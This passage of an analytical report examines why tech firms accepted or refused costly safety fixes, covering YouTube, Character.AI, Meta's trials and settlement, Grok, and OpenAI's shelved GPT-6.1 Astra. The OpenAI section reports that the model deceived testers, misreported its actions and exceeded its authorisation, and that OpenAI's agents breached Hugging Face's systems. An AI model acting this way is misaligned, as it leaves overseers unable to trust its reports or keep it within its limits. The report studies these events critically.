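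YouTube's sacrifice had a clearer benefit. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so, such as videos claiming the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site and in search results. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, up to nine outside evaluators judged each video in a sample, with doctors assessing medical claims, and engineers used these judgments to train models to find similar videos. By that autumn, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

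The 70% figure leaves out viewing by subscribers and by people who arrived from a search or a link. Anyone who had subscribed to a conspiracy channel before the change could keep watching it without affecting the figure. Still, YouTube has the most direct control over recommendations to people who haven't asked for a channel, and a 70% fall is large.

YouTube didn't publish how this affected total viewing. It said borderline videos were a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, but by then most of the fall had already happened. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose they then made up 0.5% of viewing and half of that came from the recommendations in question. Before a 70% fall, those recommendations would have supplied about 0.83% of viewing. YouTube would therefore have lost almost 0.6% of total viewing if people had watched nothing instead, or about 0.06% if nine in ten had watched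 another video. The loss was probably small, though it may have been no smaller than some losses that Meta refused to accept.

Large advertisers had suspended spending on YouTube in 2017 after their ads appeared beside extremist videos, and journalists criticised its recommendations for much of 2018. In its post, YouTube mentions neither and presents the change as part of its responsibility to users. Advertisers could plausibly have influenced the change, since they had shown they would leave, but nobody has published any internal discussion that would confirm this.

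### Lawsuits and the threat of a law

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. The ban took effect on 25 November, according to Australia's eSafety Commissioner. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the loss at about 10% of 20 million users. Some of those two million may have stayed, because the company planned other features for teenagers, but its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected many to leave. According to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*, he said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier protections, including limits on romantic conversations.

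Character.AI had little money to spare. Sacra's *Character.AI* estimates that the company's annualized revenue was $30 million in July 2025. If minors had brought in a tenth of that, the ban would have cost $3 million a year, though teenagers are probably less likely than adults to pay $9.99 a month for a subscription. The loss of future customers may have worried the company more, as it worried Instagram's growth team.

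Megan Garcia had sued over her son's death a year earlier, and other families had followed. The day before the announcement, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had announced a bill on chatbots and minors. The law firm Morrison Foerster thought the timing suggested that lawyers were behind the ban. Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. Anand denied that the lawsuits had determined the timing and pointed to new research on chatbots' long-term effects on children.

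An earlier change is stronger evidence that lawsuits mattered. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued in October 2024. The ban came 13 months later. Many teenagers had left by then, so the company gave up fewer users than it would have at the start.

The ban also depends on identifying minors. Character.AI planned to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and to ask for a face scan or identity document if that failed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that it raised questions about these checks and about chatbots' wider harms. The ban doesn't cover adults, so a lonely nineteen-year-old can still become dependent on an invented character.

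### A model that failed its tests

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was to power ChatGPT and the company's coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users about its work. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

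In April 2025 OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' unease, then rolled it back. The 2026 case differed partly because this time OpenAI had test results for the fault that worried its staff. No customer had used the model, so the tests could only predict harm. The case is therefore an example of precaution, which is arguably better than correcting a harm after it has begun.

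The direct cost seems to have been modest. Gangwar (2026) points out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only a month or two longer for an upgrade. Customers would also have disliked the fault, since a business that leaves a model to work unsupervised doesn't want it to exceed its instructions and then misdescribe the result. By contrast, people enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery, at least in tests, and a company gives up more when it withdraws something people enjoy.

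OpenAI also slowed some of its research, which is harder to dismiss as good product management. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: a July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety rules. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI has since suspended the training that lets its most capable models use tools. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what this cost. OpenAI was under pressure from the public embarrassment over Hugging Face as well as from its own findings, but no court or regulator had ordered it to stop.

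### Meta under compulsion

In a trial that opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, 29 states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children and of hiding the risks. Meta denied this. The trial was due to last until early October, but the two sides announced a settlement on 26 August. *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Meta would pay $17 billion over ten years. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) gives the total as "up to" $17.1 billion, so Meta may pay less. The full amount would be about $1.7 billion a year, or about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

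Meta also agreed to change its apps for users under 18:

- By default, they can use an app for two hours a day and not at all between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either limit.
- Notifications are off by default at night and during school hours.
- Meta must hide the number of likes and reactions on minors' posts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Young users can choose a feed that no algorithm has personalised.

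An independent auditor will have broad access to information and may talk directly to the attorneys general. This could matter more than the money, given the disputes over lawyers who edited Meta's research before executives saw it. The auditor can report findings to the states without the company editing them first.

Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, after pressing the lawyers on the details and raising concerns about how Meta was handling legal privilege. Because of the settlement, this jury will not decide what Meta knew about the harm to teenagers.

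California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said Meta would make the changes "within months". They include hiding like counts on every minor's posts. Meta had shelved that idea in 2020, so the delay is hard to blame on a lack of ability.

The new terms' effect on harm is less certain. A two-hour limit won't affect a girl who spends 90 minutes a day looking at posts that make her miserable, and none of the limits will apply to a 15-year-old whose account gives her age as 20. Few teenagers are likely to choose the non-personalised feed if they treat it as they treated Instagram's other optional features. The night block is more promising because it is on by default and teenagers can't dismiss it on their own.

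### What moved each company

| Decision | What the company gave up | What came before | What probably moved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook shows fewer viral videos, 2017 | About 5% of time spent | Scandals over fake news and election interference | Press, and concern about long-term use |
| YouTube demotes borderline videos, 2019 | Unpublished, probably under 1% of viewing | Advertisers' withdrawal and critical reporting | Press and advertisers |
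| Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors, 2025 | Up to 10% of users | Lawsuits, regulators' questions and a Senate bill | Lawsuits and the threat of a law |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | An upgrade, for a month or two | Failed tests and a breach by its agents | Its own findings |
| Meta settles with the states, 2026 | Up to $17.1 billion and an unknown amount of teenagers' use | A trial under way, and a penalty that New Mexico won separately | Law |

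Only OpenAI seems to have acted mainly on its own findings. Meta's leaders had Béjar's survey evidence in 2021, but almost five years passed before the company accepted the terms in Oakland. Meta introduced Teen Accounts in the meantime, but the states had already sued by then.

The size of the loss doesn't fully explain why companies accepted these changes and refused others. In 2017 Facebook gave up a larger share of users' time than Meta would have lost through any of its later fixes, and Character.AI risked losing a tenth of its users. Growth may explain Facebook's decision better. Its revenue was rising by 47% a year, so it could lose 5% of its users' time and still report an excellent quarter.

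These decisions were probably also easier to make because they could be reversed. Facebook could have restored viral videos by changing the ranking, and OpenAI could sell its next model to the customers who had missed GPT-6.1 Astra. But a teenager who joins a rival because Instagram feels empty may never come back. Safety features that users can see are also awkward to withdraw, as Instagram's leaders allegedly argued about Take a Break, even if the software is easy to change back.

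The cases best fit the explanation that companies act once a harm is public. Newspapers had written about fake news, conspiracy videos and the death of Garcia's son before the companies acted, and the Hugging Face breach was public before OpenAI shelved its model. By contrast, few people outside Meta knew in 2020 how many unwanted messages private accounts would have prevented. A company that refuses to fix a public harm can lose advertisers, customers or a trial, which makes the fix look less expensive.

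### When rivals don't have to follow

Companies often have a reason to wait for a rule that applies to every company. In an invented example, a time limit would cut teenagers' use of an app by 3% if every app had one, but by 8% if only that app did, because some teenagers would switch to a rival. A company prepared to lose 5% would refuse to set the limit alone but would accept it as a law. Someone who saw only the refusal would wrongly conclude that the company wouldn't give up even 3%.

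OpenAI said in its revised safety rules in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. More recently, OpenAI has called for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Its competitor Anthropic had promised to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but weakened the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

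Companies sometimes act before their rivals do. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down, and while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Character.AI described its ban as more "conservative" than its peers' policies. Competition is a poor excuse for Instagram's delay over private accounts, because TikTok had made the change first.

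The August settlement imposes time limits on Meta but not on TikTok or Snapchat, which is the kind of disadvantage companies say they fear. If teenagers switch to those apps at midnight, Meta will lose usage and the teenagers still won't get more sleep. If they don't switch, other companies will find it harder to argue that acting alone would drive their users to competitors.

### Publicity and the long run

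A cynic might say that companies announce only the sacrifices that make them look good and do little lasting harm to their business. Facebook's statements fit this view. It reported the lost hours alongside a 47% rise in revenue, and Zuckerberg predicted that the business would be "stronger over the long term". He also said that viral videos and posts by businesses were "crowding out the connections people value most", according to Business Recorder. If he was right, cutting them may have protected future use of Facebook, and we can't infer from the decision whether the company was willing to accept a lasting loss.

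But this argument makes Meta's later refusals look worse. Hiding like counts and making teenagers' accounts private would also have pleased parents and regulators. If goodwill and a healthier product could make up for a 5% loss of users' time, they might well have made up for a 0.29% loss, in which case Meta turned down a change that was good for business. If they couldn't, Facebook made a real sacrifice in 2017. The cynic can avoid this choice only by showing that viral videos were unusually bad for business. That is possible, because a feed full of strangers' videos gives people less reason to come back for their friends.

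The charge of acting for publicity is weaker against Character.AI. Announcing the ban earned it some praise, but the ban also turned away heavy users, and Anand expected them to be disappointed. Legal pressure is a more convincing explanation, but it is also a self-interested motive. A company that gives up users to avoid a larger loss in court hasn't shown how many it would give up for the users' sake.

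A company's motive matters to anyone trying to predict what it will do about the next harm, especially one that no journalist or lawyer has heard of, even though it makes no difference to a teenager who can no longer talk to a chatbot all night. The best evidence of motive would be the forecasts that managers saw when they decided. If Facebook forecast in 2017 that people would spend 5% less time on it permanently, its leaders were willing to give up far more then than in 2020, when Zuckerberg would not accept "a material tradeoff".

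## When the harm is accepted or wanted

In March 2026, juries in Los Angeles and Santa Fe had to judge what Meta knew and intended, as well as what it did. Both found that the company had done worse than make a mistake, but neither had to find that anyone at Meta wanted a child to suffer. If a company knows about a harm and continues because stopping would cost money, does it have bad intentions, or is it only unwilling to pay?

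### Degrees of fault in law

American law grades fault by what the person responsible knew and wanted. The Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template for their criminal law, defines four grades, which rise from negligence through recklessness and knowledge to purpose. Civil courts use similar grades, along with "wilful" and "malicious", whose meanings vary from one law to another. The feed that keeps teenagers up at night can illustrate these grades.

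| Grade | What a court looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company should have noticed a serious risk | Nobody checked whether notifications at 3 a.m. woke children |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious risk and ignored it without good reason | A manager read an analyst's warning and left the notifications on |
| Knowledge | It was practically certain that harm would follow | The manager had a study showing how many children would lose sleep |
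| Wilfulness | It acted deliberately and, under some laws, knew the act was wrong | The manager told parents that the app was silent at night |
| Malice | In California, it meant to injure someone, or acted despicably in conscious disregard of their safety | The manager sent extra notifications because tired children scroll for longer |

The grades overlap. A California jury could find malice in the manager who ignored the warning if it thought her conduct despicable, because conscious disregard is enough. A negligence verdict is even less specific, because a company can be negligent either by failing to look for a danger or by finding one and doing nothing.

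### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known in court as K.G.M., was 20. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. She testified that she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distorted view of her appearance, and would run to the school bathroom to check her likes. She sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, and the last two settled before the trial.

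On 25 March the jury found that Meta had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. Jurors also answered yes to Question 3 of the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), on whether Meta did "know or should it reasonably have known" that Instagram was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it. A juror could answer yes believing either that executives had read the research and ignored it or that they had carelessly never looked, so the answer doesn't show whether awareness or willingness failed. Desmarais overstated the finding in *Meta and YouTube made addictive products that harmed young people* by reporting that each company "knew".

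For punitive damages, jurors had to meet a more demanding test on a separate *Verdict Form*, which asked whether K.G.M. had shown by "clear and convincing evidence" that each company acted with malice, oppression or fraud. They answered yes for both companies. Daily Journal reported this as a finding of malice, but the form doesn't show which of the three the jurors had in mind, because a single yes covered them all.

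California law defines oppression as despicable conduct that subjects someone to cruel and unjust hardship in conscious disregard of their rights. Fraud includes deliberately concealing an important fact. Nobody can consciously disregard a danger or conceal a fact without knowing about it, so the jurors' second answer rules out honest ignorance. It doesn't show that anyone wanted to hurt K.G.M. California also allows punitive damages against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved in the conduct or approved it, which brings the finding close to the fourth level of awareness. But the jurors gave no dates, so the verdict can't show how many months Meta knew about the danger and didn't act.

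The companies mainly disputed that their apps had made K.G.M. ill. Their lawyers pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and to a therapist who had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. Meta said that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube's lawyers compared their product to television and noted that she had used it less as she grew older. These were good reasons to doubt that the apps made her ill, but they are irrelevant to what the companies knew.

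Zuckerberg testified by asking why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. The question is sensible for most products, but it is a poor defence against a charge of compulsive use, since Meta had found in its own surveys that some people felt unable to stop. One juror said afterwards that his testimony did not "sit well" with the jury.

Ten of the twelve jurors agreed on the negligence questions and nine on damages, the minimum for a civil verdict in California. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, and Google said that YouTube would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

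### The New Mexico verdict and order

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, the Santa Fe jury found that Meta violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. State investigators had opened accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* reported that the jury found two kinds of violation, misleading statements and "unconscionable" practices that took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million* (Maruf, 2026) reported that both were wilful.

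To set the penalty, jurors estimated how many people under 18 in New Mexico had used Meta's apps because nobody had properly informed them of the risks. MLex reported that they settled on 37,500 violations of each of two kinds and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for more than five times that amount. Juror Linda Payton, who thought each child was worth the maximum, said the figure of 37,500 was a compromise. It is about a fifth of the 195,453 teenagers who were using Instagram in the state each month in early 2024.

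The jury's finding of wilfulness was largely about what Meta told the public. Jurors considered statements by Zuckerberg, Mosseri and Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety. A company that deliberately misleads parents about a danger wants to hide it, but doesn't necessarily want children to get hurt. Hiding the danger can still make the harm last longer, because parents and regulators can't demand a fix for a danger they don't know about. In a separate New Mexico case that September, a jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions about subjects such as data privacy and hate speech, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

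On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). New Mexico's nuisance statute applies only to those who "knowingly" create a nuisance. The judge cited testimony about a 2018 internal report that described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". He concluded that Meta "knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement", including in ways that harm teenagers.

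According to this finding, Meta's aim was engagement. The judge compared its platforms to a factory, the posts and advertisements to the factory's product, and the harm to children to its pollution. Meta's lawyers had suggested the factory comparison to argue that a court may order the owner to stop the pollution but not to close the factory. The comparison also fits intent, because owners don't run factories in order to pollute.

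Three of Meta's expert witnesses testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought they had set aside too much of the evidence. He preferred the state's expert Zachary Ward, who estimated that 26% of young New Mexicans with symptoms of depression would not have them without social media. This is probably the weakest part of the ruling. Ward relied heavily on a 2023 survey of students, which can't fully separate cause from effect, even though he adjusted for other influences the survey covered. His estimate is also hard to reconcile with the small improvements that people report when they give up Facebook or Instagram. A higher court could reject the estimate, though, and still accept the evidence that Meta's staff had described the features as addictive.

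Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's penalty, mostly for treatment. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) lists other terms, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18 in the state. The judge did not restrict infinite scrolling or autoplay, because doing so would unreasonably harm Meta while its rivals kept those features. Meta itself had proposed most of the measures he ordered against problematic use, so it was evidently able to carry them out.

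Meta said it would appeal both this ruling and the jury's verdict. The order's requirements last five years, but that period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. The states' trial in Oakland might have produced a third verdict on Meta's state of mind that year, but it ended with the settlement that Law360 reported.

### Is accepting a harm the same as intending it?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people intend the harm they foresee. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, thought they intend every consequence they foresee as certain or probable. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, distinguishes harm that someone aims at from harm they merely foresee. In the standard example, one pilot bombs children to terrify the enemy into surrender. Another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the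 same number of children next door.

Michael Bratman distinguished the two pilots by what each would do if circumstances changed. If the children moved away, the first pilot would have to look for them, while the second would bomb the factory as planned. The coding rule's question about a free fix relies on the same idea.

The best argument for treating knowing acceptance as bad intent is that a company sometimes earns money from the harm itself. Compulsive use is an example, because Meta shows a girl advertisements during the hours when she wants to stop and can't. Warren Quinn argued that harming people is harder to justify when the agent benefits from their involvement, and on that view Meta's role in compulsive use resembles the first pilot's. Unwanted contact from strangers is different. Meta's staff found in June 2019 that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to groomers belonged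 to teenagers. The recommendations were good for engagement, but Meta gained nothing from the grooming itself.

Many people without philosophical training would call a harm intentional if the person causing it knew about it and didn't care. In 2003 Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme, knowing that it will harm the environment and not caring. Of those asked, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment, and he cared just as little, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. Jurors may reason the same way, so evidence that executives knew about a harm and didn't care could be enough for a jury to call it intentional.

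The best counterargument is that at a large enough scale, some harm is certain whatever a company does. A careful car maker knows that some of its customers will die in its cars. American courts often treat a harm as intended if the defendant was substantially certain it would happen. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, would limit this rule to harm to a particular person or a small group. Without such a limit, the law would treat every large business as intending all the accidents it can predict. A company with billions of users can predict that almost any change, including a safety feature, will hurt somebody.

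The car comparison makes social-media companies look better than they should, because drivers know that cars crash, but an eleven-year-old doesn't know what an engineer has built to keep her scrolling. That may make Meta as blameworthy as if it had meant the harm. But a diagnosis also has to help us predict what the company will do next. A large enough fine should persuade an unwilling company to fix the problem, whereas a company that wants the harm will look for a way around the fine. If someone had offered to reimburse Meta for every hour that teenagers spent asleep instead of scrolling, Meta would presumably have taken the money. Its refusals to pay for fixes are therefore failures of willingness.

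Intent also has to belong to somebody. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that a company has its own intentions, formed when its staff make decisions through its official procedures and in line with its policies. Manuel Velasquez objected that only people can intend things. On either view, it matters who approved a decision and whether they had the authority to approve it.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

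Meta's written rules once allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Reuters reported in August 2025 on the internal document that contained them, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which was more than 200 pages long. One reply it listed as acceptable praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The standards did prohibit describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, so by French's test the rules were the company's own.

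Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman Andy Stone called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Some of the people who approved this long document may never have seen the passages. But somebody distinguished romantic from sexually explicit talk and wrote examples of each, which is hard to do by accident.

Court filings from the New Mexico case, which Reuters described in January 2026, suggest that the argument had reached Zuckerberg. In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy objected to romantic chatbots that portrayed minors, and Davis agreed. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted less restrictive rules than staff had proposed. Another employee wrote that colleagues had pushed for parental controls and that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.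 Stone replied that the state had chosen its documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg directing staff to keep explicit chatbots from younger users.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because the dispute was over romantic talk that stopped short of being explicit. If the filings are right, Meta's chief executive had heard the objections about 18 months before the company deleted the passages, and that delay counts against Meta's willingness. It would count against Meta's intent only if the company had kept the romantic talk even when it had nothing to lose by removing it. Meta may have expected teenagers to use a less flirtatious chatbot less, and its forecasts of teenagers' use could settle the question.

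In court, Meta argued instead that people weren't using its chatbots as intended. Biedscheid wrote that Meta expressed "exasperated surprise" at this after spending much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools. He thought misuse was to be expected and ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chats with minors in New Mexico. Meta had already suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before the trial began.

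### Plans to attract children under 13

Instagram doesn't allow children under 13 to have accounts. Yet K.G.M.'s lawyers showed jurors an internal document that said that to win over teenagers, "we must bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps. At the Oakland trial, the states' lawyer cited a study of children of about 10 to 12 called "The Young Ones Are The Best Ones". By the lawyer's account, the study concluded that people who start earlier are more likely to stay and to earn the company money (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*).

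Meta wanted these children as customers, but the documents don't show whether it wanted them on the ordinary app or only on a separate one. It planned a separate Instagram for under-13s but paused the project in September 2021. Mosseri argued then that children were already online and that a version under their parents' control would be safer than letting them lie about their age. "Bring them in as tweens" could describe that plan, which would have been lawful with parents' consent, or tolerating 11-year-olds on the ordinary app. The retention figures also don't show that Meta could identify these children's accounts. The comparison with rivals' apps probably drew on outside market research, since Meta can't see its rivals' logs.

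The New Mexico order gives Meta's explanation some support, because the company's ability to identify children under 13 really is limited. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data from these children without their parents' consent. Biedscheid found that this also makes it difficult to train software to recognise them. Few children of that age have identity documents, so he considered it far harder to check whether someone is 13 than whether they are 18.

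The judge ordered Meta to make underage accounts easier to report by requiring fewer steps and less information, a change Meta had itself proposed. The change needs no data from the child, so privacy law can't explain why Meta hadn't already made it.

Whether intent failed here depends on which harm is meant. Nothing in Meta's documents suggests it would have refused a free way to prevent harm to an 11-year-old on Instagram, such as a message from a stranger. But if the harm is that an 11-year-old is on Instagram at all, a company that valued those children as long-term customers had a reason to turn down even a free age check. The second harm is the strongest case for a failure of intent at Meta, though it rests on extracts that opposing lawyers chose.

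### Musk's posts on Twitter

The clearest example of an owner wanting a particular result involves a much smaller harm. In February 2023 Platformer reported that Musk was angry because a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl had reached more people than his own. According to its sources, engineers worked overnight to multiply the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. That multiplier would raise a score of 0.001 to 1, well above the 0.27 that the neighbour's garden photograph scored with the newer reply weight.

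Musk said that Twitter's delivery system had been overloaded and failed to deliver up to 95% of his posts. He also said that the ranking unfairly penalised large accounts by counting how many people had blocked them rather than what share. He dismissed Platformer's source as a disgruntled employee. The code that Twitter published the next month contained a label for posts by Musk, but an engineer said the company used it only to track statistics.

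Musk's explanation doesn't refute the report, because engineers could have repaired real faults and also added the multiplier. If the report is right, this was a failure of intent alone, because everyone involved knew what the change did, removing it would have been easy, and the owner wanted it. The damage was slight, though, because most users could scroll past a post by Musk that they hadn't asked to see. The European Commission's €120 million fine against X in December 2025 concerned misleading verification badges and poor access to advertising records and research data, not the ranking of Musk's posts.

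### Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in public replies to X posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. If so, an employee acted against the company's procedures, and the intent was not xAI's. The explanation is plausible but also convenient, because Musk had often made similar claims himself and xAI didn't name the employee.

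xAI also had less excuse in May than it would have had a few months earlier. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A co-founder of xAI blamed an employee who had made that change without asking. The company therefore knew that one person could rewrite the prompt alone, and a rule requiring a second person's approval would have cost almost nothing. It promised such a review only after the May incident, when it also began publishing Grok's prompts.

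The July incident began with changes xAI made on purpose. Musk had complained that Grok repeated the views of the established media, and on 4 July he announced that it had improved. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that included instructions not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and to keep replies engaging. A chatbot with those instructions will tend to answer extremists in their own tone.

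Someone at xAI wanted Grok to be more provocative and apparently failed to test what it would say to the worst users on X. It is very unlikely that anyone there wanted it to praise Hitler, so this was negligence, or recklessness if a colleague had warned them. xAI removed the instructions as soon as the results became a scandal, which makes the case more like OpenAI's flattering update than Musk's alleged multiplier.

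The image edits are harder to excuse as an error. In late December 2025, X made it easy to alter any photograph on the site with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women who had posted pictures of themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and some of the 3 million may have shown consenting adults or invented people.

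On 9 January X restricted the public image tool to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still use the tool for abuse. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors and that Grok refused illegal requests, though hackers might sometimes trick it. His statement doesn't address the complaint of an adult whose photograph Grok had edited to show her in a bikini without her consent.

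xAI itself, not a rogue employee, had deliberately made Grok more permissive about sex than its competitors, with a "spicy" setting for videos and a flirtatious animated companion. Combining that policy with an editing button on a public site created an obvious risk that users would abuse photographs of real people. Musk at first joined in the jokes about the bikini pictures, which suggests he didn't take the harm seriously. The stricter block came only after Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok and Ofcom, the British regulator, had opened an investigation. The European Commission opened one later that month.

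The block shows that xAI had a working fix within about three weeks of launching the feature, and the timing suggests that xAI used it because of outside pressure. That fits a company unwilling to restrict a popular feature. But if staff had offered the same block in December and Musk had refused it because he liked what Grok was doing, whether or not it brought in users, the failure would have been one of intent.

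## Which condition fails most often, and how leaks distort the count

Grok edited photographs of real people into sexualised images for about three weeks before xAI blocked such edits. Facebook had far too few Burmese-speaking reviewers for about six years. A tally counts these cases equally, so the table below lists durations as well as failures. The table applies the coding rule to 17 harms, eight from feeds and nine from chatbots. Awareness here means the fourth level, when someone who could change the system knew about the harm, and action means the first substantial fix.

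| System and harm | First failure | Longest failure | Time to awareness | From awareness to action | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: hate speech in Myanmar | Awareness | Willingness | Up to 2½ years | About 3 years | Admission |
| Facebook: fake support for Honduras's president | Awareness | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly 1 year | Allegation |
| Facebook: ranking that rewarded quarrels | Awareness | Willingness | About 9 months | Almost 3 years | Allegation |
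| Facebook: fault that spread misinformation | Awareness | Ability | Days or weeks | About 5 months | Admission |
| Instagram: strangers messaging teenagers | Awareness | Willingness | 4 years 8 months | 6 years 1 month | Allegation |
| Instagram: visible like counts | Awareness | Unknown | Up to 9 years | About 6½ years | Allegation |
| YouTube: recommending borderline videos | Awareness | Unknown | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 3 years | Allegation |
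| Twitter: boosting Musk's posts | Intent | Intent | None | Unknown | Allegation |
| Tay: racist posts | Awareness | Awareness | Hours | Hours | Admission |
| Bing: hostile replies | Awareness | Awareness | About 12 weeks | Days | Admission |
| ChatGPT: flattery, April 2025 version | Awareness | Awareness | 2 or 3 days | 1 or 2 days | Admission |
| ChatGPT: flattery, March 2025 version | Awareness | Unknown | About 1 month | Over 3 months | Allegation |
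| ChatGPT: unread self-harm flags | Awareness | Awareness | Up to 8 months | A few months at most | Allegation |
| Character.AI: minors' dependence | Awareness | Unknown | Up to 2 years | 13 months | Allegation |
| Meta's chatbots: romantic talk with minors | Willingness | Willingness | None | About 18 months | Allegation |
| Grok: praise of Hitler | Awareness | Awareness | Hours | Hours | Admission |
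| Grok: sexualised edits of photographs | Awareness | Willingness | Days | About 2 weeks | Allegation |

The dates for YouTube come from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Daily Herald reprinted as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*. YouTube rebuilt its recommendations to maximise viewing time in 2012 and switched to a neural network in 2015. Before leaving in 2016, Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. The proposal went to YouTube's head of policy, and YouTube turned it down. YouTube adopted much the same idea in January 2019. If the harm began in 2012, YouTube may have been unaware of it for longer than it was unwilling to fix it, but if the harm began in 2015, the unwillingness lasted longer. Under the rule, the case therefore counts as "unknown".

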